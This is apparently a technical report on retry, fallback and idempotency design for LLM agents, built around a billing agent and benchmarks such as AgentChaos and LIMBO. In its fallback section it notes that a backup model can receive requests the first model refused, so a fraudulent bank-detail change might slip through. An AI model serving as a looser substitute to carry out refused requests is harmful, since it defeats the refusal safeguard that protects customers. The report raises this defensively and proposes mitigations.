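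The orchestrator has a clearer advantage when attempts are scarce or faults are frequent. To find out where the advantage came from, Suresh Babu and Agrawal removed one part at a time. Success fell from 99.3% to 95.7% without the classifier, and by the same amount when they removed the matching of actions to failures. Removing the verifier saved one call per task without changing the success rate, because all of these faults produced a visible signal. In a separate test with silent failures, the verifier caught every wrong answer, but it checked answers against the benchmark's own success criteria, which a deployed agent wouldn't have.

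The benchmark probably makes plain retry look better than it is, because it draws faults at random again on each attempt. A tool that returned out-of-date information the first time may therefore return correct information the second time, whereas a real outdated database would usually give the same answer again. Among runs with injected faults, plain retry completed 73% with out-of-date information and 86% with contradictory evidence, but only 63% with timeouts. The simulated tools also only look up or calculate things, so a needless retry could never charge anyone twice.

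Other features of the test favor the orchestrator. Suresh Babu and Agrawal chose the faults and wrote the table of responses, and every injected fault type matches a row in that table. They acknowledge this risk. Such a benchmark can show that the right action beats a uniform one when the system recognizes the failure, but not how often the system would recognize failures that its designers hadn't planned for.

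The main test also ran without a live language model. It included a simulated loop of reasoning and acting, which completed 94.1% of tasks, but no model read an error and worked out its own response. The figures therefore compare sets of rules with one another and don't show whether rules recover better than a model would.

A smaller test did use a live model to choose tools, write arguments and compose answers, with 15 tasks and 30 runs per method. All three methods completed every task, although plain retry recorded a successful recovery in only 6 runs, compared with 14 for each of the others. In another 60 runs, adding the verifier raised success from 96.7% to 100%, a difference of one run. The live test shows that the loop works with a real model, but the tasks were too easy to show whether it helps.

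### Unfamiliar errors and wrong labels

A classifier tuned to known error messages will leave many others unlabeled, as Woo and colleagues' rules did with two thirds of the explicit errors in ToolMaze. Broader patterns would label more errors, but some of those labels would be guesses, and a wrong label can do more harm than none.

When the rules did assign a label, it was wrong 11.6% of the time, and every wrong label presented a permanent error as a transient one. If a right label gains an amount *g* on average and a wrong one costs *h*, the labels are worth using when

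0.884 × *g* > 0.116 × *h*,

which means that a wrong label must cost less than about 7.6 times what a right one gains. Invoice lookups easily meet this condition, since a wrong label costs only a few pointless retries. Charges may not, because a second charge to a customer can cost far more than a right label saves. The error rate would also differ for another set of tools, so a developer would have to measure it.

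Labels are also useless if the model or program reading them can't match them to the right response. Mehan gave two small models the 21 MCP failures five times each, with and without a code for the cause. Llama 3.2, with about 3 billion parameters, chose the preferred response in 42 of 105 decisions without the code, 39 with it, and 95 when the message named that response. Larger models might make better use of the code, but an ordinary program can look up the right response in a table.

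Developers still have to decide what happens to errors without a label. Woo and colleagues' system leaves them unchanged for the model to interpret, while Mehan's prototype stops and escalates when it receives an unrecognized code. A billing agent could use both defaults, sending unrecognized lookup errors to the model and unrecognized charge errors to the billing clerk.

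## Setting retry and fallback rules

A retry rule sets how long to wait for an answer, how many times to try, and how long to pause between tries. If every try fails, a fallback rule determines what replaces the part that failed. Most published advice on these settings comes from companies that run large web services, and much of it is older than LLM agents.

### Choosing a timeout

A program holds memory and connections while it waits for a response, so a very long timeout wastes them. A very short timeout cuts off requests that would have succeeded, and retrying them gives the service more work.

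AWS's *Timeouts, retries, and backoff with jitter* describes how Amazon's engineers choose a timeout. They first decide what share of requests that would have succeeded they are willing to cut off, such as 0.1%. They then measure the service's response times and set the timeout so that the other 99.9% finish within it. If 99.9% of the billing agent's invoice lookups take less than 800 milliseconds, the timeout would be 800 milliseconds.

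This method needs adjusting for calls over the internet, where network delays vary, and for services with very steady response times. Suppose a database usually answers in 50 milliseconds and answers 99.9% of requests within 60, so the timeout is set at 60. If the database slowed by 15 milliseconds, most requests would time out and the clients would send them again. Amazon's engineers add some padding to the timeout in such cases.

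A timer can also cover more than its author intended. One Amazon team set a 20-millisecond timeout that worked well except right after a new version was deployed. The new servers had to open a secure connection before their first request, which took longer than that.

Timeouts are harder to set for model calls, because a model takes much longer to write a report than a one-word answer. If most of an agent's calls are short, a timeout long enough for 99% of calls could cut off nearly every report. Developers can avoid this by measuring long and short tasks separately.

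### How many attempts to allow

Each extra retry usually recovers fewer failures than the one before. Suppose that 70% of an agent's failed tool calls are transient, and that each retry clears half of the transient failures that remain. The share of all failures that *n* retries recover is then

0.7 × (1 − 0.5^*n*).

For 100 failed calls, this gives the following results.

| Retries allowed | Failures recovered | Extra requests sent |
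|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35 | 100 |
| 2 | 52.5 | 165 |
| 3 | 61 | 213 |
| 5 | 68 | 286 |

The first retry takes about three requests for each failure it recovers, and the fifth takes about 16. Retries can recover at most 70 failures, because the other 30 are permanent. If the harness could recognize and skip the permanent failures, three retries would still recover 61 failures but need only 123 extra requests.

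The formula assumes that each retry has an independent chance of success, which often isn't true in a real outage. If a database takes ten seconds to restart, three retries in the first second will all fail. Developers should therefore also consider how long an outage the retries can outlast, which depends mostly on the pauses between them.

### Pauses between attempts

With exponential backoff, each pause is a fixed multiple of the last, usually double. If the first pause is 1 second, the next ones are 2, 4 and 8 seconds. Ignoring the time the attempts take, the retries happen 1, 3, 7 and 15 seconds after the first failure, so the fourth would reach the restarted database.

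Doubling the pause soon makes it very long, so developers usually set a maximum. But without a limit on attempts, a client will keep retrying at that interval for as long as the outage lasts. Amazon's engineers almost always limit the number of attempts too. They point out that whoever made the original request has probably given up by then.

The best delay also depends on the error. According to AWS's *Retry behavior*, the standard retry mode in AWS's client libraries waits less time after transient errors, such as network timeouts, than after some other errors. A dropped connection may work again at once, but a client that has just been rejected for sending too many requests has to slow down.

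Some errors that look permanent also clear after a pause. Large databases often keep several copies of their data, and a change can take a moment to reach all of them. If the billing agent creates a customer record and looks it up immediately, it may get a 404 (not found) from a copy that hasn't received the record yet. Amazon's engineers warn that such delays make it harder to tell which errors are worth retrying. A rule could allow one retry after a 404 if the agent has just created the record, and none otherwise.

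Backoff alone doesn't stop many clients from retrying at the same moment. Suppose 1,000 billing agents lose their connection to the accounts database at the same time and each pause for exactly 1 second. The database then receives 1,000 requests at once and may fail again. Jitter, a random change to each pause, spreads the requests out. If each pause is up to 25% shorter or longer, as in LangChain's tool retry, the requests arrive over half a second, at an average rate of 2,000 per second. If each agent picks a random pause between 0 and 2 seconds, the average falls to 500 per second. The wider range protects the database better, but some agents will retry almost immediately and others will wait nearly 2 seconds.

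Google's *A Collection of Best Practices for Production Services*, an appendix to its book on running reliable services, requires backoff with jitter in every client that makes network calls. Amazon's engineers also add jitter to scheduled jobs, which would suit billing agents that all start at midnight on the first of the month. For scheduled jobs, they give each machine its own fixed offset instead of a new random one each time, because a problem that follows a regular pattern is easier to trace.

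A reply with status 429 (too many requests) or 503 (temporarily unavailable) can include a Retry-After value, which specifies how long to wait. DZone's *Why retries are more dangerous than failures* advises developers to respect it. If the email service sets this value to 30 seconds and the harness retries after 1 and 3 seconds, both retries are wasted. A sensible rule is to wait for the longer of the harness's own pause and the Retry-After value, plus some jitter. If a user is on the phone and can't wait 30 seconds, the harness should skip the retries and go straight to a fallback.

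### How retries overload a service

Retries add work when a service is least able to handle it. Suppose the accounts database can process 1,000 requests per second and normally receives 600. A fault then makes half of all requests fail, and every client makes up to three attempts. The database now receives

600 × (1 + 0.5 + 0.25) = 1,050 requests per second,

which is more than it can process, although nobody has asked for anything new. The overload causes further failures, and those cause further retries. In Google's *Addressing Cascading Failures*, the company's engineers call a failure that grows through this kind of feedback a cascading failure. It can also spread between copies of a service. When one copy fails, the others have to take over its traffic, so they become more likely to fail too.

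Retries can keep a system overloaded after the original fault is gone. Brooker (2022), in *Will circuit breakers solve my problems?*, claims that retries mostly make things worse in real distributed systems because overload so often causes the failures. AWS's article on retries is more favorable. It recommends them for rare or brief failures, where the extra load is small, and advises caution when a service may be overloaded.

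The problem grows when several layers retry the same request. If the billing agent's model calls a failing tool three times, the harness makes three attempts for each of those calls, and the client library makes three attempts for each of the harness's, the database can receive

3 × 3 × 3 = 27 requests.

With three attempts at each of five layers, AWS calculates that the load on the database could rise 243-fold.

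For operations that use few resources, Amazon's engineers prefer to retry at only one layer. They note that retrying at the top can waste work the lower layers have already done. In an agent, the top layer is the model, and each new attempt there takes another model turn, so it is usually better to retry in the harness. AWS's *REL05-BP03 Control and limit retry calls* (2022) suggests at most one retry in the lower layers, which here would mean the client library. The harness can also report to the model how many attempts it has made, so that the model has less reason to repeat the call.

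### Retry budgets and circuit breakers

A limit of three attempts per request still allows many retries if thousands of requests fail together. A retry budget limits the total number of retries instead. For example, slides from a 2018 conference, published by USENIX, describe limiting retries to 10% of a client's outgoing requests.

Suppose a group of agents sends 1,000 new requests per minute and all of them fail. With two retries each, the service receives 3,000 requests. With a retry budget of 10% of all requests, the agents can send at most 111 retries, for a total of 1,111. When only a few requests fail, the budget is large enough to retry all of them, so it has no effect.

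AWS's client libraries have used a similar limit, a token bucket, since 2016. The client spends a token on each retry, and when it runs out, it can retry only as fast as new tokens arrive, which is at a fixed rate. Each client keeps its own count, so this works best for long-running programs. If 1,000 short-lived agents each start with five tokens, they can send 5,000 retries between them before any limit applies, so agents like these need a shared count.

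A circuit breaker goes further and blocks all calls to a failing service, including first attempts. It lets an occasional test call through and reopens access when one succeeds. In AWS's current guidance for agents, *AGENTOPS07-BP01 Implement automated response and recovery mechanisms* recommends a circuit breaker for every outside service. Its example settings block calls after 50% fail within 60 seconds or after five timeouts in a row, and test the service every 30 seconds. Every agent should be able to read the breaker's state, so that the others don't wait on a service that has already failed for one of them.

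In their article on retries, Amazon's engineers prefer token buckets to circuit breakers. They found that a breaker gives a system a second mode of operation that is hard to test and can significantly lengthen recovery. A breaker can also block calls that would have worked. Suppose the accounts database splits its customers evenly between two machines and one fails. Half of the lookups fail, which trips the breaker, and the agent then can't look up even the customers on the working machine.

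Retry budgets and circuit breakers solve different problems, so both pieces of advice can be right. A retry budget protects the service from extra load, but each new request still waits for its own timeout. If that timeout is 60 seconds and a customer is waiting, a circuit breaker is more useful because it lets the harness move to a fallback at once.

### Mistakes in retry code

Experienced programmers often get retry rules wrong, even though the rules look simple. In *If At First You Don't Succeed, Try, Try, Again...?* (2024), Stoica, Sethi and colleagues studied 70 retry bugs from eight open-source applications that store and process data, including Hadoop, Kafka and Elasticsearch. The developers had labeled 15% of the bugs "critical" or "blocker", the two highest priorities.

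About a third of the bugs (36%) concerned whether to retry. In some, code did not retry after a transient error, and in others it retried after a permanent one. After an upgrade, a program that the HBase database relies on began to return a new kind of transient error, and nobody added it to HBase's retry rule for more than a year. In Hadoop, some code wrapped permission errors in a more general exception. The retry rule treated every such exception as temporary, so it kept repeating requests that the system would never allow.

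Another 33% of the bugs concerned timing and limits. Ten involved retrying without a pause, and 13 involved the limit on attempts. One Hadoop component stopped only when the number of attempts exactly equaled a configured maximum, so a negative setting let it retry forever. Another component counted every attempt twice, so it gave up after half the number the user had chosen.

In the remaining bugs (31%), the retry itself went wrong, often because the failed attempt had left something behind. For example, if one HBase operation failed after creating only some of its new files, the retry tried to create them all again and failed because some already existed. An agent that retries a half-finished file edit could have the same problem. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* found that in tasks such as recording an invoice, an agent with only a retry rule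 often repeated actions that had already succeeded.

Ordinary tests rarely catch these bugs because the errors that trigger retries almost never occur during testing. Only 0.1% to 0.5% of the applications' tests dealt with retries, and most of those checked little more than whether the code caught an exception. Stoica and colleagues built a tool that deliberately causes retry-triggering errors during existing tests and also searches source code for suspicious retry logic, partly with GPT-4. The tool found more than 100 previously unknown bugs.

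The study covers Java data systems, and Stoica and colleagues caution that its conclusions may not apply to other software. They also looked only at bug reports, so the study doesn't measure how often retry code contains a bug. But many of the mistakes, such as an incomplete list of errors or a missing pause between retries, could just as easily occur in an agent's harness. A developer who chooses fixed rules for their predictability has to test them as carefully as any other code.

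### Retrying a model call

Repeating a model call differs from repeating a database query. It is usually safe, because the reply has no effect outside the agent until the harness acts on it, but it can be expensive in a long conversation, and the second reply may differ from the first.

Models usually generate text partly at random, so a retry after a dropped connection may produce a different reply. *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026) notes that an agent in its test harness may then take a different course from the one it would have taken without the failure. The harness didn't record individual retries, so its logs don't show where this happened. Developers who need to explain an agent's behavior afterwards should log each attempt. Logs also show when a service is getting worse, which is why Amazon's engineers set alarms for unusually frequent retries.

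A harness can also retry a model call when the reply is bad, for example when it isn't valid JSON. Retrying helps if the mistake was random, but much less if something in the conversation caused it, because the same model reads the same text again.

Suppose the billing model misreads the due date on 10% of invoices. If its mistakes were independent, two readings would both be wrong on only 1% of invoices. But if the mistakes all come from invoices that write 3 April as 03/04, the model may misread the same invoices every time, and both readings would be wrong on 10%. Two matching answers would then seem to confirm a wrong date. When a reply fails a check, the harness should include the reason in the retry prompt instead of just asking again.

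### AgentChaos

Gou Tan and colleagues (2026) built AgentChaos to test how agents cope with bad replies from a model provider. The tool intercepts replies on their way to the agent and damages them, so the agent's code doesn't need to change. It can inject server errors, timeouts, empty replies, replies cut to 30% of their length, garbled text and replies in the wrong format. A fault can occur once, on every call, on a random 30% of calls, or on the first three calls.

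Tan and colleagues tested five agent systems with four models. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, they measured each system's average drop in first-attempt success rate across faults, in percentage points.

| Model | MapCoder | MAD | AutoGen | EvoMAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 48.6 | 24.2 | 19.4 | 18.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 49.3 | 18.3 | 21.4 | 23.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 46.5 | 17.7 | 15.4 | 19.9 |
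| Seed-1.8 | 46.8 | 19.1 | 20.0 | 20.6 |

MapCoder lost by far the most with every model. It is a pipeline in which a planner, a coder and a debugger each build on the previous step's output, so a fault in an early step affects every later one. A single early fault reduced the success of pipeline systems by up to 84 points. AutoGen and EvoMAC work in repeated rounds, so they have more chances to correct a bad step.

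AgentChaos' *Evaluate agent robustness before deployment* claims that the systems rank in the same order with all four models, and that robustness therefore depends on an agent's architecture and not on its model. But the order changes in its own figures, where EvoMAC lost the least with Claude and the second most with each of the other models. The results do show that a fragile architecture stays fragile whichever model it uses, but they don't show that the model makes no difference.

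The most useful finding for retry rules is that shortened replies did the most harm, because they looked like normal output and the agents carried on with them. The systems usually detected more obvious faults, such as server errors and timeouts, and tried again. Existing diagnosis methods identified shortened replies in only 4.3% of cases.

A retry rule that reacts only to error codes would miss a reply that was cut off. Many providers state why a reply ended, so a harness can check for replies that stopped at the length limit, and for empty ones. If a reply reached the limit, the harness needs to raise the limit or ask for a shorter answer, because an identical request would probably stop at the same point. The check won't catch every case, since a connection can also break before the provider sends a reason.

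### Kinds of fallback

If retries fail, or aren't worth trying, the harness can switch to a substitute. The billing agent has several options.

| Substitute | Example | What may get worse |
|---|---|---|
| Another model | A second provider's model takes over during an outage | It may use the tools differently or answer less accurately |
| Another tool | A second currency service supplies the exchange rate | Its rate may differ slightly, or its reply may use another format |
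| Older data | The agent uses yesterday's exchange rate | The customer may pay slightly too much or too little |
| A reduced task | The agent records the payment and leaves the receipt for later | The customer waits for the receipt |
| A person | The billing clerk finishes the job | It takes longer, and nobody may be available at night |

These options can form a chain. For a failed tool, AWS recommends an equivalent tool first, then a reduced service, and finally a person. If several agents can't coordinate, AWS suggests letting one agent do a simpler version of the work.

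A substitute model needs more preparation than the one line of configuration that adds it. The developer has probably written the prompts for the first model, and the second may respond to them differently. It can also react differently to errors, as the small models that Woo and colleagues tested did. Its context window may also be too small for it to take over a long conversation.

Switching to a fallback model can also change safety behavior. A developer might add a second model only to cover outages, but in LangChain's Deep Agents it can also receive requests that the first model refuses. If the billing model refuses to change a customer's bank details because the request looks fraudulent, a less cautious substitute might make the change. A developer can avoid this by ending the run when the first model refuses, or by sending the refused request to a person.

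Older data works well when the information changes slowly and the agent is given its age. Yesterday's exchange rate may be good enough for an estimate, but yesterday's account balance could lead the agent to charge a customer who has already paid. The harness should attach the date, because otherwise the model will probably present the data as current.

Reducing a task often means separating reading from writing. AWS's *REL05-BP01 Implement graceful degradation to transform applicable hard dependencies into soft dependencies* describes a system that can still answer questions from read-only copies when its main database is down, and can queue new records until the database returns. The billing agent could likewise keep looking up invoices and queue its new entries, but it would have to tell the user that a queued entry is not yet saved.

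Escalating to a person is the safest substitute for a risky action, but people can handle only so many cases. If an outage sends 500 invoices to one clerk and each takes five minutes, the clerk has almost 42 hours of work. A rule that escalates every failure may work on a normal day but not during an outage, so the harness should escalate urgent cases first and hold the rest until the service returns.

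### When the substitute fails too

A substitute improves availability most when it fails at different times from the original. Suppose two model providers are each down 0.5% of the time. If their outages are independent, both are down together for

0.005 × 0.005 = 0.000025

of the time, so at least one works 99.9975% of the time. In a 30-day month, that leaves about 65 seconds without a model, compared with 3.6 hours for a single provider.

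If 0.3 percentage points of each provider's downtime have a shared cause, such as a data center that both use, the two are down together at least 0.3% of the time, and availability falls to about 99.7%. The agent then has no available model for more than two hours a month, and adding the second provider removes only about 40% of the original downtime.

A developer can't find this overlap in providers' published figures, so they have to look for what the two options share. Two models from one company may share a login system and a spending limit. Even models from different companies will fail together if the agent reaches both through one gateway and that gateway fails. AWS tries to avoid shared causes of failure by giving each group of data centers separate power and network connections. It also avoids releasing changes to several groups at once, because a faulty update could disable all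 of them.

### Amazon's argument against fallback

Amazon almost never uses fallback in its own services, for reasons Jacob Gabrielson explains in AWS's *Avoiding fallback in distributed systems*. He defines fallback more narrowly than most writers on agents do, as using a different mechanism to get the same result. He calls switching to another copy of the same service failover, and considers it much safer.

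His main example is an outage in about 2001. Amazon's shopping website had begun to show delivery times for each product. The web servers read these times from a cache, a store of recent answers, because the database behind it couldn't handle so many requests. If the cache failed, each server would query the database directly. This worked for months, until all the caches failed at around the same time and every server queried the database at once. The whole website went down, and so did Amazon's warehouses worldwide, which depended on the same database. Without the fallback, customers would only have missed the delivery times.

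Gabrielson argues from such cases that a fallback is hard to test under realistic conditions, since it may start only when many machines fail together. It may also run so rarely that a bug stays hidden for years, by which time the programmers have forgotten how the code works. He adds that a fallback is usually worse than the main method in some way, or the system would use it all the time. He would rather spend the effort on making the main method more reliable.

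Agents can cause the same kind of failure as the 2001 outage. Suppose 1,000 agents normally find customers through a search index, and their fallback is to read through the whole accounts database. If the index fails, they all start reading the database at once and soon overload it, so agents that only use it to record payments can't reach it.

AWS's current guidance for agents nevertheless recommends fallback chains for tools and models. This conflicts with Gabrielson's position less than it seems to, because he writes about services that Amazon builds and can improve itself. Most agent developers use another company's model and can't make it more reliable, so a second model may be their only protection against an outage. His objections still apply to that second model, particularly the one about code that rarely runs.

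He recommends using an essential fallback as often as possible in normal operation, so that problems appear early. A billing team could send 2% of its ordinary invoice questions to the second model every day. This would slightly lower quality or increase spending, but the team would learn within days if the second model had stopped working with its tools. If that is too risky, the team can cause the failure on purpose in a test system. AWS suggests doing this every quarter in its guidance on automated recovery, and at least monthly in *AGENTREL06-BP03 Regularly test degraded system performance*.

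Gabrielson also suggests removing the need for a fallback by fetching data in advance. Amazon sends login credentials to its customers' servers ahead of time, and the credentials stay valid for hours, so a short failure in the delivery system has no effect. The billing agent could download the day's exchange rates each morning instead of requesting one for every invoice.

AWS warns agent developers against substitutes that lower quality without telling the user. When an ordinary program loses a feature, the gap is often obvious, but a weaker model still writes fluent answers, so users may not notice the change. Because the harness makes the switch, it can add a notice itself, such as "This estimate uses Monday's exchange rate". Leaving the notice to the substitute model is less reliable because the model's input may not identify it as a substitute.

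### Letting the model find its own substitute

Instead of preparing a substitute, a developer can leave the model to look for one. *Hell or High Water* (Wang, Hager and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models do this, using 830 questions about database contents and 4,450 functions for answering them. Each question had at least two separate solutions. The model used a search tool to find suitable functions. When it first called a correct one, the test could disable that function and return a message such as "function_987 is currently unavailable. Please try a different function."

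| Model | Correct without failures | Correct with a disabled function |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 71.4% | 41.1% |
| GPT-4o | 60.5% | 38.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 64.0% | 38.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 42.3% | 23.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 64.1% | 35.3% |

Every model lost more than a third of its correct answers, although the message was clear and another solution always existed. Larger models in the same family answered more questions correctly overall, but their accuracy still dropped when a function failed.

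The search caused most of the failures. In 53% to 66% of the failed runs, the right function never appeared in the model's search results. In another 12% to 26%, it appeared but the model didn't use it. When Wang and colleagues gave Qwen only the three functions that a question needed, with no search, disabling one of them reduced its accuracy only slightly.

A prepared substitute avoids this search because the developer has already found the right function. Wang and colleagues didn't test one, so the size of the benefit is unknown. In many of their questions, the alternative was a combination of two functions, with the first's output passed to the second. A developer would have to write code for each such combination, which is practical for a billing agent with three tools but not for an agent with thousands.

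In a separate test with no working solution, Llama 3.3 often stopped early, while Qwen 2.5 usually continued until it ran out of turns. A prepared list of substitutes has an obvious end, so the harness can stop and notify someone when the last one fails.

These results are from 2024-era models, and Wang and colleagues left out the most expensive ones, including models that reason at length before they answer. Current models are much more capable, so the drop in accuracy may be far smaller, but they may still do better with fewer options. If a developer can't choose in advance one substitute that suits every case, a shortlist of three or four approved tools would save the model most of the search and still let it choose.

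## Repeating an action that may already have taken effect

When the billing agent's charge times out, the agent can't tell whether the customer has paid, but it still needs the charge to happen exactly once. According to AWS's *REL04-BP04 Make mutating operations idempotent*, it is simple to guarantee either at most one charge or at least one, but harder to guarantee both. A client can ensure at most one charge by sending the request only once, or at least one by resending it until it gets a confirmation.

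### What a timeout can hide

Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, distinguishes five states that a request can be in after the agent sends it.

| Hidden state | Example | What the agent sees | What the agent should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never executed | The charge request got lost on the way | Timeout | Send it again |
| Executed, reply lost | The customer has paid | Timeout | Record the payment |
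| Still in flight | The request is in a queue and will run later | Timeout | Avoid sending a second, separate charge |
| Partly executed | The agent sent ten invoices to the database in one call, and the database saved five | Timeout | Send only the missing five |
| Executed twice | The network delivered the charge request twice | Success | Refund one charge, if it ever finds out |

A retry rule that reacts to timeouts has to treat the first four states alike. A model can do better by looking up the customer's charges to check whether one has gone through. But the lookup returns an empty list both when the request was lost and when it is still in flight, so the model can't tell which happened. After a double delivery, the agent gets an ordinary success response and has no reason to check for a second charge.

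In *Did it happen?*, Sun (2026) tested models on pairs of identical timeouts, where the action had taken effect in one case but not the other. Li reports that Sun used 81 software engineering scenarios and five models. The models retried blindly about half the time unless they had a stable idempotency key or a way to query the action's status.

Li used similar pairs to test whether agents can tell the two cases apart. The agents took the same first action after the timeout in 87% of the pairs. Two runs of the same case matched 82% of the time, so the agents evidently couldn't tell which case they were in.

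### Why checking first can fail

Li proves that checking whether the charge went through, and resending it only if it didn't, can't guarantee a single charge if the service doesn't support idempotency keys and nobody knows how long a request can stay in flight. The proof compares a request that never runs with one that runs after a delay.

1. If the request never runs, the customer pays only if the agent sends it again. An agent that always completes the task must therefore resend it within some time *T* after the timeout.
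2. If the request is only delayed, the agent gets the same replies and lookup results until the delayed charge shows up.
3. The agent therefore acts the same way and resends the charge within *T*.
4. If the delay is longer than *T* + λ, where λ is the time a completed charge takes to appear in lookups, the original request runs after the resend and the customer pays twice.

A more capable model can't avoid this, because the information it needs doesn't exist yet. An agent can avoid some duplicates by sometimes giving up instead of retrying, but this leaves some work undone. If it retried the charge in half of these cases, it would duplicate half of the delayed charges and leave half of the lost ones unpaid.

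Suppose the agent sends a $200 charge. Lookups show charges as soon as they complete, and a delayed request runs after 90 seconds. The last three columns show the total charged so far.

| Time | What happens | First request lost | First request delayed | Delayed, same key on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | The agent sends the charge | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| 30 s | The request times out | $0 | $0 | $0 |
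| 35 s | The agent looks for a charge and finds none | $0 | $0 | $0 |
| 40 s | The agent sends the charge again, and it succeeds | $200 | $200 | $200 |
| 45 s | The agent looks again, finds one charge and reports success | $200 | $200 | $200 |
| 90 s | The delayed request, if there is one, reaches the service | $200 | $400 | $200 |

Checking would be enough if the service guaranteed a maximum delay. For example, if no request ran more than 90 seconds after a timeout, and charges appeared in lookups within 20 seconds, the agent could wait 110 seconds after the timeout and then trust an empty list. Li notes that few services document such a limit.

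### Why repeating the same key works

Li also proves that a very simple rule is enough if the service supports idempotency keys: resend the request with the same key until the service confirms it. The service must execute the request for each key at most once, return the original result for repeats, and resume an interrupted batch where it stopped.

Every copy of the request carries the same key, including a delayed original and a copy the network delivered twice, so at most one copy takes effect. The agent keeps sending until it gets a confirmation, so at least one does. This proves that the request takes effect exactly once, and the agent never needs to find out whether an earlier attempt took effect.

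Real services meet these conditions only in part. Stripe's *Idempotent requests* says that Stripe saves the first result for each key and returns it for every repeat, even if it was a 500 error. An agent that keeps resending with the same key after such an error may never get a confirmation. Switching to a new key would be risky because the first attempt may have taken effect, so the agent should look for the charge or ask the billing clerk. Stripe doesn't save errors that occur before execution begins, such as invalid parameters and rate limits, so the agent can retry those requests after resolving the problem.

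Keys can also expire. Lead Bank keeps them valid for 48 hours, so an agent that resumed a failed batch after a three-day weekend could repeat a payment. The service must also be able to check its record of past keys. If the payment company Adyen loses access to its record, it returns a 503 error and suggests either pausing or sending requests without a key. Only pausing is safe for a charge that may already have gone through.

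The agent's code must also send the same idempotency key each time it retries a request. AWS's *AGENTREL06-BP04 Implement idempotent task execution patterns* warns that most teams go wrong when they generate keys. If the code creates a new random key or uses the current time at each retry, the service treats every retry as a new request. AWS recommends computing the key from the workflow's ID, the type of task and the content of the request.

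When a model retries a charge, it may reword the description, which would change a key computed from the full request. If the key is computed only from the customer and the amount, a $200 bill in October gets the same key as a $200 bill in September. If the service still has September's key on record, it will treat the October bill as a repeat and never charge it. The invoice number is a better basis for the key, and the harness should save the key before the first attempt.

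### The LIMBO experiment

To measure how often agents duplicate actions, Li built LIMBO, a simulation of six services, including billing, email and software deployment. Agents perform twelve kinds of task, such as charging two or three customers for an invoice and then notifying the finance team. LIMBO injects a failure at a chosen action and records every effect in a ledger that the agent can't see. Grading uses only this ledger and the final state of the services. A double charge counts as a duplicate even if the agent refunds it later.

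Li ran 25,930 episodes, each a single attempt at a task, with nine models. The episodes ran in a plain agent loop and in three production harnesses: GitHub Copilot CLI, Hermes and Codex CLI. In the standard version, only billing and one social media platform accept idempotency keys. Every task ends with an instruction to perform each action exactly once.

Li counts six of the models as frontier: GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.7. The two weaker models in the table are GPT-5.4 mini and Microsoft's MAI-Code-1.1-Flash. Li left the ninth, GPT-4.1, out of the combined results because it completed only 87% of its planned runs.

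| Failure | Can an immediate lookup settle it? | Duplicates, frontier models | Duplicates, weaker models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timeout after the action took effect | Yes | 0.5% | 18% |
| HTTP 500 error after the action took effect | Yes | 8% | 47% |
| Timeout with the request still in flight | No | 56% | 70–71% |
| Request delivered twice | No | 74% | 75% |

Frontier models almost always check before they retry after a timeout. Server errors mislead them more often, perhaps because they look like definite failures. In one run, GPT-5.4 mini immediately resent an email after a 500 error, although the first one had already gone out. Agents completed 99% of the tasks in which the action had never run, so a general reluctance to retry doesn't explain the low duplicate rates.

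Every model did badly when the request was still in flight, but some did much worse than others. GPT-6 Astra duplicated the action in 25% of these episodes and Claude Opus 5.5 in 68%. In one run, Astra asked the simulated operator about a timed-out LinkedIn post instead of posting again. The delayed post appears after 90 seconds, and the operator, who can see what happened, takes 15 simulated minutes to answer, so the post is already up when the answer comes. Across all models, duplicates occurred in only 1% of the 84 in-flight episodes where the agent did not resend the action.

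The double-delivery rate is a poor measure of the models. All eight had nearly the same rate because none got an error to react to, so the 74% mostly reflects how many of LIMBO's actions lack protection against repeats. Li also injected the failures, so these percentages measure what happens after a failure, not how often a deployed agent creates duplicates.

### Lookups that lag

Some agents waited before sending the action again, but they timed the wait from the wrong moment. Li found a duplicate in all 123 late-request episodes where the agent waited at least a minute before resending. Nearly all of these episodes involved lookups that show new records only after a documented lag.

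Suppose the list of sent emails lags by 120 seconds, and the agent's request to send an email times out after 30 seconds. The agent waits another 120 seconds, checks the list at 150 seconds and finds nothing. But if the email went out at 90 seconds, it won't appear until 210 seconds. The agent allowed for the lag in the list but not for the delay in sending the email.

An unreliable lookup can be worse than none. Frontier models duplicated 28% of unprotected actions when lookups were immediate and 31% when they lagged, but only 13% when there was no lookup. Without a lookup, they asked the operator in 87% of episodes. Only one platform in this comparison lacked lookups, and the operator always answered correctly, so a real agent might gain less from asking.

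### Keys compared with waiting

Li then changed LIMBO so that every action that was unsafe to repeat accepted a key. Four models attached keys in 98% of the episodes with a failure, and the overall duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4%. The rate fell from 61% to 9% for requests still in flight and from 74% to 7% for double deliveries.

The remaining duplicates came from agents that sent the first attempt without a key or changed the key when they retried. None of the 432 late-request resends that reused the original key caused a duplicate. When the first attempt had no key, 68% of 56 resends caused one. A harness can prevent both mistakes by attaching the key itself and replacing any different key the model supplies later.

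Li also tested waiting as a substitute. When delayed requests always ran after 90 seconds, a wrapper that waited 120 seconds before checking achieved exactly-once success in 99% of episodes. Models that were offered keys achieved 91% because they didn't always reuse them. The results differed greatly when the delay varied between 40 seconds and 2 hours.

| Response to a timeout | Exactly-once success | Average task time (simulated) |
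|---|---|---|
| The model decides | 34% | 2.8 minutes |
| Wait 5 minutes, then check | 67% | 6.1 minutes |
| Wait 15 minutes, then check | 71% | 14.3 minutes |
| Wait 1 hour, then check | 84% | 49.9 minutes |
| Offer a key for every action | 92% | 0.9 minutes |

Li chose this range of delays and didn't measure it at real services, so the percentages could be quite different elsewhere. Waiting is a good option if a provider guarantees a short maximum delay. Without such a guarantee, a developer can't know how long to wait.

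### Retries the model never sees

Li also tested a client that automatically retried timeouts, server errors and rate limits up to three times, without adding keys. Exactly-once success across four models fell from 72% to 50%. The client repeated the action before the model saw any error, so even the strongest models had no chance to check whether the first attempt had taken effect.

Ordinary measurements, such as task completion and the number of tool calls, could easily miss this harm. With automatic retries, the agents still completed nearly all of their tasks and made an average of 6.6 tool calls instead of 8.7, so a team that tracked only those measurements would probably consider the retries an improvement.

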